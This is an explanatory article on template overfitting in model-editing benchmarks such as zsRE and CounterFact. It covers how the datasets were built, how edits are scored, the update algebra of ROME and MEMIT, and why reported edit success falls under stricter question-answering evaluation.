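# Template overfitting in model-editing benchmarks, and how to test for it

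## How do zsRE and CounterFact test a model edit?

Model editing means changing one fact, or a chosen list of facts, in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model stores its factual knowledge in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training, and no single weight holds the fact that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia. An editing method therefore has to compute a change to the weights, or add a component to the network, so that one answer changes and the others stay the same.

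Researchers judge model-editing methods mainly on two public datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. In both, the editing method receives the new fact in one fixed sentence or question, called the editing template. Researchers then query the edited model with the same wording, with rewordings, and with questions about other things. Template overfitting occurs when an edit passes on the template and its close variants but fails on other prompts that depend on the same fact, such as a question in another format or a longer task. A benchmark's ability to detect this failure depends on its prompts and its scoring rule.

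### What an edit changes

One CounterFact record tests an edit that moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara, where they really are, to Glasgow. The edit request consists of a subject *s* (Gazi University), a relation *r* (location of headquarters), an old object *o*ᶜ (Ankara), an edit target *o*\* (Glasgow) and the prompt used to make the edit, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The new fact is deliberately false so that a model is unlikely to have seen it in training. If the edited model answers "Glasgow", the answer therefore almost certainly comes from the edit.

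*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the task formally. Given a model with parameters θ and a revision (*x*, *y*, *a*), where *x* is an input, *y* the model's current answer and *a* the desired answer, the goal is to find new parameters θ′ under which the model prefers *a* on *x* and every prediction that does not depend on the revised fact stays the same. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) named three properties of a good edit: reliability, generality and locality. If the edit updates the prime minister of the United Kingdom, it is reliable if the model gives the new name when asked the question used for editing, general if it also does so for "Who is the UK PM?", and local if its answer about Messi's football team stays the same. Later papers mostly call these properties efficacy, paraphrase score (or generalization)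 and specificity. An edit under-generalises if it lacks generality, and over-generalises if the model also gives the new answer where it is wrong, such as Glasgow in place of another city.

Nobody can list every prompt that depends on a fact, or every prompt that does not, so each benchmark tests only a sample of each kind. De Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they approximate "all other predictions" with a finite set. If the sample is narrow, an edit can look complete when it isn't.

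Models are usually edited because facts go out of date and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. In a realistic example from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wrote the winners of the November 2022 American congressional, senate and governors' races into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edits succeeded on every editing prompt and on 94% of rewordings of those prompts.

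An alternative to editing the weights is to supply the fact in the prompt. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) does this with a store of new facts and a retriever that looks up the relevant one for each question. The drawback is that every query depends on the lookup and carries extra text. Still, editing is not clearly better. De Cao and colleagues themselves noted that models answering from their weights alone predicted less well than models that retrieve context. Some editing research instead aims to find out where and how a network stores facts.

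### The families of methods

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the one new statement. In 2020 Chen Zhu and colleagues added the constraint that no weight may move by more than a small amount ε, or ‖θ′ − θ‖∞ ≤ ε, in the hope that a small change in the weights would do little damage elsewhere. De Cao and colleagues objected that because networks are highly non-linear, even a minimal change to the weights can produce completely different outputs on many inputs.

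Learned editors are auxiliary networks trained to make edits. MEND (Mitchell et al.) transforms the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would change the weights, into a better update. For each edit, MEND's training includes a reworded question and an unrelated one, and the loss penalises a wrong answer to the first and any change in the output on the second. A learned editor can therefore learn patterns from whichever dataset supplied the rewordings.

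Locate-then-edit methods find the layers that matter for recalling a fact, then rewrite weights there so that the model's internal representation of the subject leads to the edit target. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one middle layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J, and can write thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the update to directions that leave the layer's output unchanged for a sample of the knowledge it aims to preserve.

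Added-memory methods keep the original weights and store the new facts separately. GRACE attaches a table to one layer and replaces the layer's output whenever the incoming activation is close enough to a stored entry. WISE edits a copy of part of the network and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original for each query.

### How zsRE came to be a test of editing

Omer Levy and colleagues published zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) in 2017 for extracting relations from text by asking questions. De Cao and colleagues turned it into an editing benchmark because it already contained human-written rewordings of its questions. Their new split has 244,173 training and 27,644 validation instances, counting all the paraphrases.

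Human rewordings covered only about 30% of the dataset, so De Cao and colleagues generated the rest by back-translation. They used machine-translation models to translate each question into German and back into English, which gave 25 candidates per question. They then discarded every candidate that the unedited model answered differently from the original question. This filter removes bad translations, but it also removes sound rewordings that the model answers differently. An edit would probably have most trouble with those, so the remaining test is fairly easy. Some of the machine-made rewordings are also clumsy or change the meaning. De Cao and colleagues' own editor scored 86.5% on the machine-made rewordings and 92.1% on the human ones, and they suspected that the translations caused the difference.

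They also needed new answers to install, which they took from the model's own list of candidate answers to the question, leaving out the top one. Each new answer is therefore plausible (usually a person replaces a person), and the model already gave it a high probability before the edit.

Mitchell and colleagues later added an unrelated question to each record in the dataset to test locality. Researchers have used this version in two ways, because a record can hold both a true answer and an invented alternative.

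*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, uses the true answer as the edit target, whereas *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* describes a test set of 1,038 questions with counterfactual targets. Two scores labelled "zsRE" may therefore come from different tasks.

### How CounterFact was built, and why

Meng and colleagues criticized zsRE for three reasons. First, its edits were too easy. Peter Hase and colleagues had already observed in 2021 that the standard benchmarks often tested answers to which the model assigned a high probability before the edit. Second, its locality questions came from a huge space of possible facts, even though an edit is most likely to have unintended effects on similar subjects. Third, it didn't test the text that an edited model generates freely.

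CounterFact, their replacement for zsRE, has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to install. Its facts come from ParaRel, a curated collection with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. For each fact, Meng and colleagues used one template as the editing prompt and two others as paraphrase prompts. They drew the false object from the objects that occur with the same relation elsewhere in ParaRel, so Glasgow is a believable place for a headquarters, though not a likely one for this university.

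To test locality, they searched the Wikidata database for other subjects with the same relation and old object, in this case organisations with headquarters in Ankara, and sampled up to ten "neighbourhood" prompts. They expected the model to represent these subjects much as it represents Gazi University, so that a crude edit would affect them too. Finally, they wrote generation prompts by hand that draw on the fact without asking for it directly.

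The two example records in the ROME paper show the difference:

| Part of the record | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Panzer 58 | Gazi University |
| Editing prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| Old object | (none) | Ankara |
| Edit target | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false) |
| Rewording | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
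| Locality prompt | When did the wave hill walk off end | Agricultural Bank is headquartered in |
| Answer that should stay | 16 August 1975 | Ankara |
| Generation prompt | (none) | The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including |

CounterFact's paraphrase prompts can include unrelated text before the rewording, which the ROME paper's account of their construction does not mention. The rewordings stand alone in the Gazi University record, but in a record printed in the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, "It is found in the Indomalayan realm" precedes "Percy Snow plays in the position of" (Snow is an American football player). *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) also describes the paraphrases as rewordings with unrelated text in front. The paraphrase score therefore tests both new wording and distracting context,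 and you can't tell from a low score which one caused the problem.

### The scoring rules

CounterFact compares two probabilities. Write *P* for the probabilities that the edited model assigns, *pᵢ* for the editing prompt of record *i*, and count a bracket as 1 when the inequality inside it holds and as 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[P(o_i^{*}\mid p_i) > P(o_i^{c}\mid p_i)\big]$$

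$$\text{Paraphrase score} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p\,\in\,\text{paraphrases}(i)}\big[P(o_i^{*}\mid p) > P(o_i^{c}\mid p)\big]$$

$$\text{Neighbourhood score} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p\,\in\,\text{neighbours}(i)}\big[P(o_i^{c}\mid p) > P(o_i^{*}\mid p)\big]$$

The inequality is reversed in the last line because the old object is still the right answer for the neighbours. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) prints it the wrong way round, which taken literally would reward edits that damage the neighbours' answers. Many papers also report the harmonic mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any one is low.

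The rule is lenient. Suppose that after the edit the model gives Istanbul a probability of 30%, Glasgow 4% and Ankara 3%. The edit counts as a success because Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, even though the model's most likely answer is Istanbul. Some records also meet the rule before any edit. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had an efficacy of 22.2% before editing, so it already ranked the false object above the true one in more than a fifth of the records.

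zsRE requires more than a comparison with one rival: the right token has to be the most probable of all. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model produces text one token at a time. In ordinary generation, or autoregressive decoding, the model continues from the tokens it has itself produced, so a wrong first word can lead the whole answer astray. Under teacher forcing the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens in place of its own and checks only the next one. For an edit target *o*\* of *T* tokens, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* gives the zsRE efficacy as the average share of tokens that the model gets right in this way:

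$$\text{Efficacy}_{\text{zsRE}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[o^{*}_{i,t} = \arg\max_{v} P\big(v \mid x_i,\, o^{*}_{i,1},\dots,o^{*}_{i,t-1}\big)\Big]\right]$$

Here *xᵢ* is the editing question and *v* ranges over the vocabulary. The paraphrase score uses the reworded question instead of *xᵢ*. The locality score uses the unrelated question and its correct answer.

Teacher forcing can inflate a result because the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have generated different ones. For example, suppose the target is "Illinois Institute of Technology", with each word treated as one token, and the model would begin its own answer with "University". The model gets the first token wrong, but once the evaluator supplies "Illinois", it may well predict the other three correctly. It would then score 75% for an answer it would not have generated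 on its own.

CounterFact has two further measures for free text. Consistency compares the word statistics of the generated passage with those of Wikipedia articles about subjects that actually have the target property. Fluency is an entropy measure that drops when the model repeats itself, as one edited model did when it wrote "medicine" repeatedly in a passage about Pierre Curie. The fluency measure is coarse, since fifteen volunteers who compared passages for Meng and colleagues noticed a loss of fluency after ROME edits that did not show up in the entropy scores.

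### What the second dataset revealed

Meng and colleagues ran the same editors on GPT-2 XL with both datasets. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Editor | zsRE locality | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
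| De Cao and colleagues' editor | 24.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Locality scores on zsRE differ little between methods, because the unedited model answers so few of the unrelated questions correctly that a bad edit can do little damage. On CounterFact, the same methods differ widely. Plain fine-tuning carries over to most rewordings but also gives many neighbours the new answer. Constrained fine-tuning spares most of the neighbours but fails on half the rewordings. Efficacy alone doesn't reveal this difference, since constrained fine-tuning scores 99.1% and plain fine-tuning scores about the same.

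ROME's lead calls for some caution because the same team designed the method and the test. ROME also computes its edit over copies of the editing prompt preceded by random text, a form close to that of the released paraphrase prompts. The learned editors in the table, meanwhile, had been trained on a different task. When Meng and colleagues retrained them on CounterFact, their paraphrase scores rose to 95.8% and 97.0%, about level with ROME, but their neighbourhood scores fell to 6.9% and 5.5%. Unfamiliar training data therefore does not explain ROME's advantage in locality.

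zsRE and CounterFact remain the standard tests. *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (2024) called them the most widely used datasets in the field and noted that almost every editing method had been tested on them. *MetaKE* (March 2026) used both. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (January 2026) defines its measures by the CounterFact formulas, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) runs its edits on CounterFact. Convenience probably helps, since the Bau Lab, the research group behind ROME, offers CounterFact and ready-made zsRE splits for download from one page.

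Sample sizes vary a lot between papers. Meng and colleagues used 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL, *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) used 1,000, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* used 100. With 100 records, an efficacy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, wider than many of the gaps between competing methods.

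## Why can an edit succeed on its own prompt and fail elsewhere?

Most editing methods compute their change to a model from a single sentence, so the effect on other sentences is a by-product. Whether that effect is the intended one depends on where in the network the method makes the change and on how the model represents the other sentences internally.

### Two forms of template overfitting

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an edit that changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. An ideal edited model would incorporate the new fact and otherwise stay the same. It would answer "Who established Microsoft?" with Steve Jobs and "When was Microsoft founded?" with 1975, as before. Template overfitting means that the real edited model gives the same answers as the ideal model on the template and its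 close variants but not on other prompts.

An edit under-generalises when *A*(*x*) depends on the new fact but the model does not give *A*(*x*), as when it still answers "Bill Gates" to a question in a new format. An edit over-generalises when the model gives the edit target although *A*(*x*) is something else, as when it answers "Steve Jobs" to "When was Microsoft founded?" One answer can show both faults. If the model answers "Steve Jobs" to "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?", it has failed to reason from the new fact and has given the edit target where the answer should be a college.

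Papers on editing differ on which fault they call "overfitting". Zhang and colleagues define "Editing Overfit" as a raised probability of the edit target on questions that contain the subject or the relation, so their term covers only over-generalisation. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues use "overfitting" for under-generalisation and "underfitting" for cases where a model gives the new answer for unrelated subjects. *ALOE* (2026) offers a clearer description, in which an editor must decide both what to write and which internal states should receive it, the "address" of the edit. If the address is too narrow, the edit misses rewordings, and if it is too broad, the edit changes answers that should stay the same.

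### Failures with other causes

An edited model can also give wrong answers because repeated editing has damaged the whole model, rather than because of template overfitting. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one CounterFact fact at a time, the neighbourhood score declined continuously as the edits accumulated. A badly damaged model also fails on prompts that share neither subject nor relation with any edit, so an evaluator can detect the damage by testing the model on such prompts before and after editing.

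The model may also have been too weak for the task before the edit. Unedited GPT-J gave the right answer to Zhang and colleagues' two-step questions with an average probability of only 12.6%. A fair test therefore needs a comparison. The evaluator can ask the unedited model the same kind of question about facts it already holds, or put the new fact in the prompt and ask again. If the model fails there too, the edit did not cause the failure.

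A scorer can also mark a successful edit as a failure. For example, a scorer that checks only whether the answer begins with "Glasgow" would reject "The university has its headquarters in Glasgow".

Finally, a failed edit can still look precise. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) used MEMIT to give GPT-J 100 new facts about one subject in a single batch. Specificity was 1.00, but efficacy was only 0.27. The method had changed too little to have much effect on other facts. This is why the definition requires success on the template.

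### How a prompt can leave the template

A test prompt can differ from the editing prompt in at least six ways. The examples below again use the edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, with the editing prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".

| What changes | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
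| Question format | Answer in one word: which city hosts the headquarters of Gazi University? | Glasgow |
| Preceding text | Ankara has several large universities. The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Form of answer | True or false: Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara. | False |
| Reasoning steps | In which country does Gazi University have its headquarters? | United Kingdom |
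| Length | Write a two-page guide for new students at Gazi University. | A text that places the headquarters in Glasgow throughout |

The standard paraphrase scores measure only whether an edit survives rewording and, in CounterFact, irrelevant preceding text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests edits with relevant preceding text. For example, after an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the test puts "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" before the editing prompt, and the word "iPhone" makes the model more likely to revert to Apple.

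A prompt can reword either the relation or the subject's name. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited a model to place Slovenia in Antarctica, then asked it about the "Republic of Slovenia". The name matters a great deal for locate-then-edit methods because they use it to find the stored fact. In ordinary use, several of these changes occur together, since users ask in their own words, in the middle of a conversation, and expect a paragraph in reply.

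### The identifiability argument

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why success on the template does not guarantee success on these other prompts.

1. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token after every possible opening, including openings that nobody has ever written.
2. An edit request supplies a target distribution *p*, which covers only the text of the new fact. The method changes the weights until the model's distribution *P* fits *p*. The usual measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

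$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,P]=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{P(x)}$$

3. A text to which *p* gives zero probability adds nothing to this sum. The question about the founder's college does not occur in the edit request, so its probability under *p* is zero.
4. Models that answer this question in different ways, even in opposite ways, can therefore fit the edit equally well.
5. Editing nevertheless ends with one particular model. The inductive biases of the procedure select it, meaning everything apart from the data that favours one solution over another, such as the weights before the edit, the choice of layer and the settings of the optimiser.

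A perfect fit to the edit therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer to the question about the college. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) present the theory behind this in *Position* and show the effect in a small experiment. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings such as "ab" and "aabb", which obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* follows a *b*. They then gave the model openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", which never occur in the training data, and checked whether its completions still balanced the numbers. They did so 43.7% of the time, on average over 20 training runs. Two other models, one with extra training on helpful examples and one on harmful ones, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates, so test loss could not be used to predict how each model would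 treat the unfamiliar openings.

Reizinger and colleagues also point out that models with different weights can have exactly the same input–output behaviour. These models may start to behave differently if they are trained further. The same can happen when a model is edited repeatedly.

The argument shows only that good generalisation is not guaranteed. ROME passed nearly all of CounterFact's rewordings, even though they also have zero probability under the edit data, so the argument alone is not enough to predict which prompts will cause trouble. It also simplifies what editing methods optimise. ROME has a term that protects existing knowledge, and MEND's training includes reworded questions. Both narrow the set of acceptable models, but neither comes close to covering every question that depends on a fact.

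Step 5 is the useful part because it directs attention to each method's biases. These can be mundane. For example, Ye and colleagues trace part of the overfitting to a learning rate that most locate-then-edit methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. They also think the editing method doesn't have to handle everything itself, since a capable chat model can recall the new fact and reason from it in steps. For locate-then-edit methods, the main bias follows from the algebra of the update.

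### How ROME writes a fact

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. The last step of the MLP multiplies a vector *k* by a weight matrix *W*. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table, in which *k* is a key that identifies the subject and *Wk* is a value that encodes the information the model retrieves about it.

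Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found no correlation between where a fact appears to be stored and where an edit succeeds, which weakens the case for using causal tracing to choose a layer.

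ROME first computes the key. The state at the subject's last token depends on the text before it, so Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts *xⱼ*, each of 2 to 10 tokens, before the subject *s* and average the results:

$$k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) explains that the averaging is meant to keep the key from representing only one phrasing of the prompt.

Next comes the value. ROME leaves the weights alone at this stage and searches for a vector *z* that makes the model produce the edit target when it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token:

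$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_{z}(o^{*}\mid x_j+p)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{z}(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big]$$

Here *p* is the editing prompt and *p*′ is a prompt of the form "Gazi University is a". The KL term penalises any change in how the model continues *p*′, so that the model still describes Gazi University as a university. Apart from that term, the value depends only on how well the editing prompt leads to the target.

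The last step changes *W* to a new matrix *W*′ with *W*′*k* = *v*\*, while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible. Let Δ = *W*′ − *W*, and let *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are the old keys. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text. If *W* already fits the old pairs as well as a matrix can, then Δ adds tr(Δ*C*Δᵀ) to the squared error on them. Minimising this under the constraint Δ*k* = *v*\* − *Wk*, with a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives Δ*C* = λ*k*ᵀ, so Δ = λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ. The constraint fixes λ, and the result is

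$$W'=W+\frac{(v^{*}-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

To find the effect on another prompt, multiply *W*′ by that prompt's key *k*′:

$$W'k'=Wk'+\beta(k')\,(v^{*}-Wk),\qquad \beta(k')=\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The edit thus applies the same change, *v*\* − *Wk*, to every prompt, scaled by a number β that is 1 for the editing key and falls as the prompt's key becomes less similar to it.

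### An example in two dimensions

Let *C* be the identity matrix and let the editing prompt have the key *k* = (1, 0). Suppose that the first coordinate of a value favours Ankara and the second favours Glasgow, and that the original matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then *Wk* = (1, 0), which is Ankara. The edit should produce *v*\* = (0, 1), so the change is (−1, 1), and the formula gives

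$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The next table shows the effect of the edit on four prompts.

| Prompt | Key | Share of the change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing prompt | (1, 0) | 100% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Rewording | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| More distant rewording | (0.4, 0.92) | 40% | (0.86, 0) | (0.46, 0.4) |
| Another organisation in Ankara | (0, 1) | 0% | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

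The rewording with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change, which is just enough for Glasgow to overtake Ankara. The more distant rewording receives 40%, so Ankara stays ahead. The other organisation keeps its old value, as it should.

The example also shows that the edit adds a signal for the new answer without erasing Ankara. This signal is too weak to override Ankara when the key differs too much from the one used in the edit. Yan and colleagues draw the same conclusion for real models in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. In their GPT-J experiments, the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after a ROME edit.

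### How similar real keys are

Yan and colleagues measured this share in LLaMA-2 for 100 CounterFact records. It generally fell below 40% when they replaced the subject's name with another name for the same thing, and ranged from 20% to 90% when they added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt. The 60% in the example is higher than usual for a new name but within the range for a long context.

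Yet ROME still gave the new answer for 61% of the rephrased names. A likely reason is that the change is large. Yan and colleagues found that the optimised values are much longer vectors than the original ones, so even 40% of the change may be enough to reverse an answer. But a large change also does more harm when it reaches the wrong subject. In about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text, Yan and colleagues found many unrelated passages with keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about assists that ended in "Kobe", the name of another basketball player.

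The choice of layer to edit also matters. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* compared the subject keys of original and reworded prompts in GPT-J and found that their cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Accuracy on reworded questions fell from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% for edits at layer 20. This fits the account above but doesn't prove it, since a later edit also leaves fewer layers in which the model can use the new value.

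The example sets *C* to the identity matrix, but in a real model *C* stretches some directions far more than others, which can turn a small difference between keys into a large one. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, studied statements, questions and instructions about the same fact in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys were very similar, with cosines from 0.88 to 0.92, but changing the format shifted the edit's output by about 26 units, compared with about 17 when they replaced *C* with the identity matrix.

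When they made several edits to one subject at once, a random shift of about 23 units was enough to make the edit unreliable, whereas a single edit tolerated about 93. By their own measure, this effect explains failures of joint edits, but single edits have a wide margin. Liu and colleagues also found that the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.04 in one comparison. This is compatible with the close matches Yan and colleagues found, because a search through millions of tokens can find a near neighbour even when two arbitrary subjects are far apart.

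### Words that come after the subject

In a model of this kind, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts "X was founded by", "X was founded in" and "X was not founded by" are identical up to the end of X, where the model computes the key. The three keys are therefore equal, β is 1 for each of them, and all three prompts receive the full change, although it is right for only one of them.

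Dong and colleagues confirmed this with sentences that stated different facts about the same subject. The distance between the sentences' keys at the subject's last token was exactly 0. This also explains why MEMIT did so badly on their batches of facts about one subject, since it had to make one key produce several different values, which no matrix can do. Success dropped sharply with only two such edits in a batch and fell below 50% with ten, while batch size barely affected edits to different subjects. Fine-tuning, which doesn't use a key, did no worse when the subjects were the same.

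Only the later layers can distinguish the three prompts. According to Meng and colleagues, the value for X normally carries many of its properties, and attention at the end of the prompt selects the one that the remaining words call for. This selection may no longer work after an edit, because the search for *v*\* rewards any vector that produces the target after "X was founded by". One such vector encodes "the founder of X is Steve Jobs", while another has an effect closer to "whenever X appears, say Steve Jobs". The only other prompt in ROME's objective, "X is a", does little to distinguish between them.

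This is a concrete case of step 4 of the identifiability argument, and Ye and colleagues use it as their main example of an ambiguous bias. In their tests, MEMIT edits often came close to the cruder rule. On questions about the same subject but a different relation, the edited models preferred the edit target to the right answer in 70 to 75% of cases. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a similar failure with negation, where edited models tend to give the target after both "X is" and "X is not".

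The opposite fault appears when a prompt depends on the fact but never names the subject. The model then does not compute the subject's key from the name, so the edit may have little effect on the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits facts in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not alter "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

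Most later methods still anchor an edit to the subject. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still listed this as an open problem, noting that such methods struggle when the same subject appears with other relations or in other contexts, particularly in long texts.

### What MEMIT changes

MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers. It first finds the state that the subject's last token should have at the last of these layers, then closes the gap to that state one layer at a time. In GPT-J, layer 3 covers a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. Meng and colleagues spread the edit out because earlier work suggested that smaller weight changes make an edit more robust.

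Within each layer, MEMIT also relaxes ROME's requirement. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME demands that the new key produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error. For a single edit that asks a layer for the change *r*, the update becomes

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{1+k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

This differs from ROME's update only in the denominator. A reworded prompt therefore still receives the same share β of the editing prompt's change as it would from a ROME edit at that layer. Any gain must come from editing several layers, since a rewording that matches poorly in one layer may match better in another, and from editing early layers, where keys vary less. The gain was limited in Yan and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-2, where MEMIT gave the new answer for 73% of rephrased subject names, 12 points more than ROME, but its locality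 was about five points lower.

Like ROME, MEMIT averages over short texts placed before the prompt, but these texts provide little variety. Park and colleagues note that they begin with common words such as "The", "Because" and "I", which have little bearing on the fact. The value vectors varied far more with texts built from the subject, the old object and the edit target, so MEMIT's optimisation does not include the contexts most likely to interfere with the edit. Park and colleagues also found that the value vectors for different contexts were further apart after a MEMIT edit than before it.

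This kind of averaging can only help with text before the subject. "X was founded by" and "X was founded in" have the same key when MEMIT makes its first change, in layer 3. That change is the same for both, so their keys still match in layer 4 and every later layer MEMIT edits.

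## How much of the reported success comes from the scoring rules?

Editing methods routinely score near 100% on the prompt used for the edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on ordinary question answering instead, and the average success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Some of that drop comes from template overfitting, and the rest comes from how researchers turn a model's output into a score. The paper's controlled experiments let us roughly separate the two.

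### The same edits in an ordinary question-answering test

Yang and colleagues wanted to test edits that somebody might need, so they built a dataset, QAEdit, from three public question sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. QAEdit has 19,249 questions, and its edit targets are true answers. For example, one record pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the target "Horacio Coppola". They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly.

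The study tested six methods (MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning) on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Every edit started from the original weights and was scored in two ways. The usual scoring presents the bare editing question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer and counts the share of matching tokens. The stricter scoring puts "Please answer the question:" before the question and lets the model generate its own answer until it produces a stop marker, such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges whether the answer is right.

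The 38.5% figure is the average for Llama-2-7b-chat. The average across all three models is 38.9%, compared with 95.6% under the usual scoring. Scores also fall sharply on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's questions are not the main reason for the drop. The edits had not wrecked the models either. After single ROME edits, Llama-3-8b still had a locality score of 92% under the stricter scoring, though after FT-M edits the score was only 61%.

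Individual methods differ widely from the average. GRACE succeeded on 1 to 2% of QAEdit questions and WISE on 2 to 22%. Without these two added-memory methods, the average drop is smaller but still large, from 94% to 56%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE and GRACE rank second and third of the six methods under the usual scoring, but fifth and last under the stricter scoring.

### Four changes to the scoring

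To find out what causes the fall, Yang and colleagues varied one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. This table puts their comparisons in sequence, with each column adding one change to the column before it. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Usual scoring | Instruction added | Model continues from its own tokens | Judge replaces token match | Model stops by itself |
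|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Adding the instruction lowers most methods' scores by five to seven points, although such instructions usually improve the answers of the unedited Llama-3-8b. GRACE's score falls by 59 points, presumably because a few extra words move the activation too far from its stored entry.

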